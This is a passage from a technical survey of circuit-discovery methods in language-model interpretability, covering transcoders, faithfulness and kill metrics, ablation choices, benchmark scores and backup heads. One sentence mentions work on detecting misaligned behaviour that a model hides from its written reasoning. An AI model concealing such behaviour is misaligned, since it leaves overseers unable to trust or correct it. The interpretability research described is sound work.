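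The trace identifies the head that fetched the answer and the MLP layer that made it attend to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues' graph identifies neither, because it holds attention fixed and sums the routes through different heads. Their graph does show how the answer is built up, with Texas as a separate step that they could replace with California. Franco and colleagues' account of their trace has no step for Texas. By the time head 18.5 attends to "Dallas", the information about Austin is already at that position, and ACC++ does not trace the MLP layers that may have put it there. Its automatic labels are also less specific, such as "predictable continuations" for one signal that reaches "Dallas".

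The two traces are of different models, so the missing step doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B gets from Dallas to Austin without using Texas as an intermediate step. A direct comparison is feasible. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features, reports that an open-source library for making attribution graphs supports Gemma 2 2B and that several groups have reproduced many of Anthropic's findings.

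### Errors and unstable features

Learned features miss part of the computation, which is the most obvious objection to them. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues reply that error nodes at least make the missing part visible, but sometimes that part includes everything of interest. When they gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes.

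The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, researchers need to know why these "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires knowing which prompts to compare.

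The features may also depend on how the transcoder was trained, not just on the model. Franco and colleagues list two known drawbacks of learned dictionaries: they can be unstable, and the data may not determine a unique set of features. Dictionary size also matters. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders split such concepts into even narrower features. Grouping features by hand makes the graph less sensitive to these splits, and interventions can confirm that a group has the expected effect. Neither shows that another training run would have led to the same groups.

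### Whether training rewards the wrong circuit

In February 2026, a forum post titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that a transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still give the wrong account of how the model computes it. The researchers built a network by hand that decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons,

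$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\; \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\; \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\; \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. One of the first two neurons outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two does so if $c$ and $d$ differ. A neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly to the second layer. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, whereas separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

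The post attributes this to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features would have lengths adding up to 4. Extending an early feature to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there, even when the model computes something new in those layers.

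Results from language models fit this explanation. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The choice of transcoder also changed the explanation of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

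The researchers concede that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2 2B, and that a lookup table may be feasible only in a network with very few possible inputs. But the steering experiment is evidence about the model itself, and it favours the separate transcoders in this case. A commenter replied that a different account of the internal computation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers answered that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently.

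The proposed remedy is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that a feature writing to four layers gets the same penalty as four features writing to one layer each. The researchers hadn't tried this, but another commenter had while training transcoders for Qwen 3, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This is a single informal result, but it suggests that the joined vector may not be the main cause.

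Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the separate transcoders were about as faithful as the cross-layer ones. Separate transcoders aren't a reliable standard of truth either. In an example from a note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, a transcoder for a one-layer network that computes absolute values can use a different mechanism from the network itself. When the two types of transcoder disagree, researchers have to intervene on the original model to find out which explanation is right, if either is.

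### Tracing without a replacement model

Another option is to use the MLP neurons themselves, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in their work on subject–verb agreement. Franco and colleagues describe this approach as gradient-based circuit tracing without a surrogate model. Because the neurons are part of the original model, there is no reconstruction error, and the units don't change from one surrogate training run to another. But a neuron can have several unrelated meanings, so a small circuit of neurons may be harder to interpret than a larger circuit of features.

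Ameisen and colleagues also compared their features with neurons and found both kinds of transcoder substantially better on all their measures. But they selected neurons by activation, setting every neuron below a threshold to zero, whereas gradient-based tracing selects them by their estimated effect on the output. How active a neuron is doesn't determine how much it affects the answer. Their comparison therefore doesn't rule out good circuits made of neurons, and they expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

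Yin and colleagues find circuits among sparse autoencoder features without using interventions or gradients. They record the features' activations on many prompts and use sparse linear regression to predict each later feature from a few earlier ones. The method takes little enough compute to use on large dictionaries, and it gives one circuit for a whole task. However, an edge means only that one feature helps to predict another. Both may depend on something the regression left out, so the edges still need testing by intervention.

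Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since changed its focus. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's earlier aim as understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Its current work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

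## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

A circuit is a hypothesis about the original model, whether it comes from patching, the weights or an attribution graph, so researchers have to test it on that model. Without changing what the circuit includes, they remove information about the prompt from either the circuit or the rest of the model and measure what the model does. A good circuit should produce the behaviour by itself (faithfulness), and the model should lose the behaviour without it (necessity). Removing the circuit should leave other tasks intact (specificity), and every part of the circuit should be needed (minimality). A circuit can have some of these properties without having them all.

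### Faithfulness and necessity

Let $m(K)$ be the average score, such as the logit difference, when the components in the set $K$ compute normally and all the others take their values from a contrast prompt. If $N$ is the set of all components and $C$ is the circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

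Here $m(N)$ is the intact model's score and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score after patching every component. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone reaches the model's full score. Kill, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced with JuntaLearner, measures necessity. It is 1 if patching the circuit lowers the score as much as patching every component does. Kill equals 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. If a circuit scores 1 on both measures, it can produce the behaviour on its own and the rest of the model can't.

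Suppose two heads can write "Mary" to the output. Head A normally writes it, and head B writes it only when A has not. The proposed circuit contains only A.

| Components that compute normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All | 4 |
| None | 0 |
| Only A | 4 |
| All except A | 3 |

This circuit has a faithfulness of (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1, but its kill score is only (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 0.25, because B takes over when A is removed. Adding B to the circuit raises the kill score to 1 and leaves faithfulness unchanged. In GPT-2 small, backup heads similarly take over when the name movers are removed. A circuit of only the inhibition heads would probably have low faithfulness and a high kill score, since the model depends on these heads but they don't write the answer themselves.

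*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned both properties into strict statistical tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The independence test requires that the model without the circuit do no better on prompts where the intact model does well than on other prompts. Two circuits compiled into tiny transformers passed both tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, including the indirect object circuit, none passed the equivalence test and only a small induction circuit passed the independence test. The equivalence test is harsh, though, because a circuit that scored even slightly below the model on every prompt would fail it.

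### Specificity and minimality

Removing a circuit can destroy a behaviour by breaking something that many tasks share. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP layer is enough to remove every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. They measure specificity by subtracting the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

$$\text{net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{kill}_j(C)\} .$$

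If removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 but also lowers performance on other tasks by 70%, the net score is 0.2. Taking the maximum with zero prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting damage to another. In Qwen3 1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest gave kill scores that matched those of the strongest methods on four of five tasks. But the net score was negative for three tasks, so removing these heads hurt the other tasks more than the target. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for several tasks.

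To test minimality, Shi and colleagues measure how much the circuit's score changes without a given edge $e$:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, s(C) - s(C \setminus e) \,\big| ,$$

where $s$ is the score on a single prompt. Almost any edge has some effect, so they need to know how large an effect an unnecessary edge would have. They estimate this by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the path's new edges and recording the change, 10,000 times for the indirect object circuit. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if its effect does not stand out from these.

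Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the circuit for indirect objects and 50% from the circuit for the greater-than task without reducing faithfulness. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for unnecessary edges, but they could still remove a few without reducing faithfulness. The random edges in that small model had almost no effect, so an edge with even a trivial effect could pass.

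### What to put in place of an ablated part

All these scores depend on the value that replaces a part's normal output. Replacing the output with zero removes everything the part wrote. Replacing it with an average over many prompts, or with the value from a contrast prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. In the indirect object task, every prompt calls for a name, so *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Averages suit researchers who want to know only how the model chooses between the names.

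This explains why Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the circuits of their two compiled transformers perfectly only when it replaced values with zeros. In one of those models, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with one from a contrast prompt preserves this information, so the edge appears unnecessary, while replacing it with zero removes the information. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the edges needed when the replacement comes from a contrast prompt. The same search and two others then recovered these circuits perfectly.

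A fourth option is an optimised value, a constant vector trained to reduce task performance as little as possible. It doesn't depend on any particular contrast prompt, and any remaining drop in performance is more likely to come from lost information than from an unsuitable replacement. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran edge attribution patching with each kind of value and compared the resulting circuits. Contrast prompts gave the best results overall, and optimised values did about as well as averages. However, the final evaluation also used contrast prompts, which favours circuits found the same way. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, averages and optimised values recovered the right edges slightly better than contrast prompts.

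Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, and had left each head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Other reasonable combinations of choices gave scores from below 0% to above 100%:

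- Values from single contrast prompts gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring token positions, and so keeping each head everywhere or removing it everywhere, lowered the scores.
- Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised them. With token positions specified, the median was well above 100%.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values also raised them.

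The score even depends on whether one averages the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's, or divides for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the first method gives 100% recovery. The second gives 137.5%, the average of 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely. A few reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

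Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who define a circuit as a set of edges should test exactly those edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points for circuits that copy repeated sequences in Pythia models. The stricter test lowered the score for copying but raised it for circuits that identify indirect objects, so researchers can't correct for the difference afterwards.

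The replacement value also affects tests of necessity. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from contrast prompts, removing the indirect object circuit changed GPT-2 small's scores more than removing the entire model did. This did not happen when they used zeros. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which parts of a model matter, while causal scrubbing also tests researchers' claims about what those parts do. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues base the method on the observation that a hypothesis about a model implies that certain activations are interchangeable.

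Suppose the hypothesis is that an inhibition head sends the name movers only whether the first or the second name is repeated. Its output on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" could then be replaced with its output on any other prompt that repeats the second name, whatever the names, place and object. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant could be replaced with those from any prompt. The procedure makes these replacements at random, working back from the output and applying the same rule to each part's inputs. If the model then does worse, some part carries information that the hypothesis leaves out. It should do somewhat worse here, because Wang and colleagues showed that the inhibition heads transmit the name as well as the position. By their formula, if a random name has no effect either way, the logit difference should fall from about 3.3 to 2.3.

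Causal scrubbing swaps activations between prompts in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas the swaps in distributed alignment search should change the answer in a predicted way. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts by Redwood Research, applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

The full method treats every path from input to output separately, so that one head can pass different replacement values to different later components. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the test impractical. A vague hypothesis also passes the test too easily. If it describes the whole network as a single step from prompt to answer, it permits no replacements inside the network and can't fail. A good score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis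 allows many activations to be replaced.

### Looking for prompts on which the circuit fails

An average can hide a small group of prompts that the circuit handles badly. In their search for such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 original prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts for each of three tasks. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and of the circuit:

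| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst prompts for the indirect object circuit often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace), possibly because components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. The greater-than circuit had no comparable weakness, since its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Those cases combined a very late year in the original prompt with a very early one in the contrast prompt, so the two prompts allowed very different answers.

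Like the maxima, the means in the table are strikingly high. If the model gave all its probability to one token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token about 0.6%. The divergences are high partly because this test is harder than the usual one. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and the contrast prompts could mention a different place and object, so a circuit can choose the right name and still do badly.

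Random sampling finds bad prompts but not necessarily the worst. With 1,282 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. No sample size gives a similar guarantee for the maximum. The indirect object prompts also used only eight objects, so sampling them would have missed any failure that depends on another object.

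### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because so much depends on the details of the test. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise those details. Its circuit track covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Each prompt has a fixed contrast prompt. The final scores come from a private test set, which for indirect object identification uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A second track evaluates methods for locating variables. Distributed alignment search did best on that track, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

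A method submits circuits of several sizes, usually by ranking all the edges and keeping the top ones. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk ,$$

which the benchmark approximates from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits contain parts that help the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the parts that support a behaviour, and others wanted every part that affects it, including those that work against it.

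In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Measuring the exact effect of each edge was not reliably better, although Mueller and colleagues could only run it on fewer prompts. On the model with a known circuit, exact measurement ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 81% for one version of EAP-IG.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report what three teams added later that year. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of several methods. Nikankin and colleagues discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts and controlled the share of helpful edges. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths instead of single edges. These are the private test results for indirect objects:

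| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5 | CMD, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Averaged methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The methods differ little in CMD on GPT-2 small, where even the oldest one is close to perfect. They have more room to improve on the harder science questions, where the best CMD in Arad and colleagues' comparison was 0.18.

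The two scores in a row must come from different circuits. For any single curve, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. Presumably one score ranks edges by how much they help, and the other by the size of their effect in either direction. A method's place on the leaderboard therefore reflects how well it can pursue each aim separately, and doesn't show that it has found one circuit that achieves both.

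By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method. Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference, which is close to what CPR measures.

### Circuits that outperform the model

A CPR far above 1, called overshoot, means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. A circuit that overshoots because it leaves out the negative name movers may help identify the parts that support an answer, but it is not an accurate account of how the model reaches its output.

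Overshoot can also hide failure in the CPR. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.4 over half the range of sizes and 1.6 over the other half. The CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. The CMD is 0.6 rather than 0, because the faithfulness of every circuit is 0.6 away from 1.

Both scores also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than 50% of the edges make up half of the range of sizes, while those with fewer than 1% make up only 1% of it. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

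Vaidyanathan and colleagues designed the circuit recognition score (CRS) to avoid both problems. For a curve $h$ measured at sizes $\ell_1 < \dots < \ell_J$,

$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j} ,$$

where $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the model therefore counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The curve can show faithfulness, kill or net.

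The choice of summary metric can reverse a comparison between two rankings. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour with even the smallest circuits. A second recovered none of it until the circuit held about 1% of the heads, then overshot the full model. The second ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD, while the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59). However, CRS caps faithfulness at 1, so a circuit with five times the model's logit difference scores as well as one that matches the model.

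On the benchmark's public test data, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for Matryoshka Attribution, this time using whole components as the parts. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, and the higher CRS for faithfulness. JuntaLearner did better on kill and net. On 1 − CMD, summed over 12 model-task pairs, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution therefore averaged 0.08 per pair, below the roughly 0.25 expected from a random ranking. The low score reflects its training target more than the method itself, which can use any loss. Training it to match the model's output, instead of maximising the logit difference, might remove much of the overshoot.

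### Controls to report

A faithfulness score means little without the scores of random circuits of the same size. Shi and colleagues build these by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit has enough edges, then compare 100 of them with the circuit under test. Beating random circuits of equal size is easy, because a small random circuit is unlikely to contain a complete working route. The indirect object circuit was more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits also help in judging whether a circuit is necessary. Removing the Python documentation circuit did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from outside it, but not more than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model. As a further control, some researchers repeat the search on a network with randomised weights.

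A circuit should be tested on prompts that were not used to find it, and these should contain new names as well as new sentences. The benchmark sets a good example by using private names and objects. However, its multiple-choice task has only 50 private test questions, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Reporting the spread across prompts and the worst cases, along with the mean, would show whether a circuit matches the model on most prompts or only on average because its errors cancel out.

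Testing specificity requires other tasks that the model can perform, because damage wouldn't show on a task it already fails. When testing GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore left out a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, though they used it for the larger models. They also computed the kill and net scores for attention heads only, because the effect of the first MLP layer would have obscured all the others. These scores therefore can't show whether a circuit's MLP layers are specific to its task.

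## Backup components and other interactions

Most scores for the parts of a circuit rely on a counterfactual test, in which a part matters if the behaviour changes without it. A standard example from the philosophy of causation shows how this test can fail. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. By the test, her throw made no difference, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough.

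When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A ranking based on ablating one component at a time would therefore place the name movers too low and might leave out the backups.

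### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backups are one kind of interaction, in which the effect of one part depends on the state of another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe interactions as logic gates. Suppose two heads feed a later part. In an AND gate, the later part responds only if both heads supply their signals. In an OR gate, either signal is enough. In an ADDER gate, the two contributions add up. Here 1 stands for a head with its normal output and 0 for a corrupted head:

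| Head 1 | Head 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one head. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one. The response changes by these amounts:

| Experiment | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore one head | 0 | 1 | 1 |

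Noising misses OR gates, and denoising misses AND gates. A step-by-step search such as ACDC finds only one of the two heads in an OR gate. It discards the first head it tests because removing that head changes nothing, and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which head ends up in the circuit.

A fully dormant backup is harder to find than a head in an OR gate. It writes nothing in the good run, so corrupting it has no effect, and neither does restoring its good-run output in the bad run. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, such a backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects as an irrelevant head.

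Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure interactions by comparing the two directions of patching. For any component $c$,

$$\text{noising}(c) = \text{denoising}(c) + \text{interaction}(c).$$

In the example above, the interaction is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. By contrast, all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads are among the top 26 heads by noising effect, but only one is among the top 26 by denoising effect.

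The difference between the two rankings depends on the contrast prompt. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.51 when the contrast prompts had three new names and 0.92 when they swapped the original two. The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when everything downstream responds linearly. It was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs. A search method can therefore do well on compiled models without being able to handle backups.

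The same experiments suggest that not all eight backup heads act as substitutes for the name movers. Three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. These three already write the answer in the intact model, and noising ranks them too low. Head 10.2 behaves like a substitute, since its noising effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Some of the compensation comes from heads that stop suppressing the answer, such as negative name mover 10.7, whose effect changes from −1.25 to 0.27.

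The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign, which none of the three gates describes. Corrupting every head outside Wang and colleagues' circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already corrupted.

### How much models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour a model that has backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much every other layer directly changed the logit of the model's top answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often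 raised that logit more. They named this effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the model doesn't lose when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found that models from several families partially repaired the loss of many later heads. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

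Some of this repair happens without backup components. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Small groups of MLP neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output also helped, because they cancelled less once it was removed.

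Normalisation does not explain the backup behaviour in the indirect object circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their growth in importance and stood out more clearly from other heads.

### Pinning possible substitutes

One way to recognise Suzy's throw as a cause is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Under that condition, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. Theories of actual causality, which deal with the causes of particular events, call the facts held fixed witnesses. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this idea to circuits in *Slaying the Hydra*, the paper that introduced JuntaLearner. When they corrupt a set of heads $M$, they pin a set $W$ of later heads to their outputs on the original prompt, so that these heads cannot compensate:

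$$\text{noising}(M; W) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x'),\; W \leftarrow W(x)\big).$$

In the earlier example, head B writes "Mary" only when head A has not. If we corrupt A and let the rest of the model recompute, B writes "Mary" instead, so the logit difference falls only from 4 to 3 and A scores 1. If we also hold B at its output from the normal run, where it doesn't write "Mary", the logit difference falls to 0 and A scores 4.

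In GPT-2 small, pinning reverses the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Without pinning, the backup name movers score 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. With pinning, the average scores over many choices of witnesses are 1.16 for the primary name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

The averaging is necessary because no one choice of witnesses suits every head. The inhibition heads affect the answer mainly through the name movers, so pinning the name movers would block their main route. Pinning also can't reveal head B, which does nothing in the original run. B's role appears only when an experiment corrupts A and B together and the logit difference falls by 4 instead of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over sets of corrupted heads as well, and call the result the witness-integrated set effect:

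$$\text{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\big[\text{noising}(M; W)\big].$$

Testing every set is impossible even with 144 heads, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to try:

1. Give every head an adjustable score, starting at 0.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. For each set, pin a random choice of later heads. Depending on the settings, this is none, half or all of them.
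4. Corrupt each set on a batch of prompts and measure the average fall in the logit difference.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour heads that make the fall larger. Selecting the top $k$ isn't differentiable, so the gradient comes from a smooth approximation.
6. Move to a smaller $k$ when the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out. The standard sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

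Large sets reveal effects that need several heads at once, and the smaller sets then separate the important heads from those that just happened to be in the same sets. The final ranking sums the gradients each head received during training, with a cap on each step's contribution.

The table shows circuit recognition scores for the kill, faithfulness and net measures, averaged over five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Noising, EAP and EAP-IG rank heads by signed effect.

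| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does barely better than ordinary noising. The tuned version does better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores the table reports. On GPT-2 small, where the backups are best documented, JuntaLearner, noising and EAP scored within a few hundredths of one another on almost every task. JuntaLearner's advantage was clearer on Llama, where it beat the baselines on all three measures. It was also faster there, since its running time doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the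 slowest task it took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising every head took 97. On the two smaller models it was 2 to 8 times slower than noising.

Pinning contributed little to these results, and the standard setting for each model pins no heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimate that pinning every later head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, they estimate that it improved the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets and shrinking them helped on every model and every measure. So far, pinning has been more useful for explaining why the name movers rank low than for finding circuits.

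### Searching for backups and gates

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of primary heads that the researcher already knows. It ablates every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present}).$$

Here $E$ is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. The method can therefore be used without specifying the right answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of zero.

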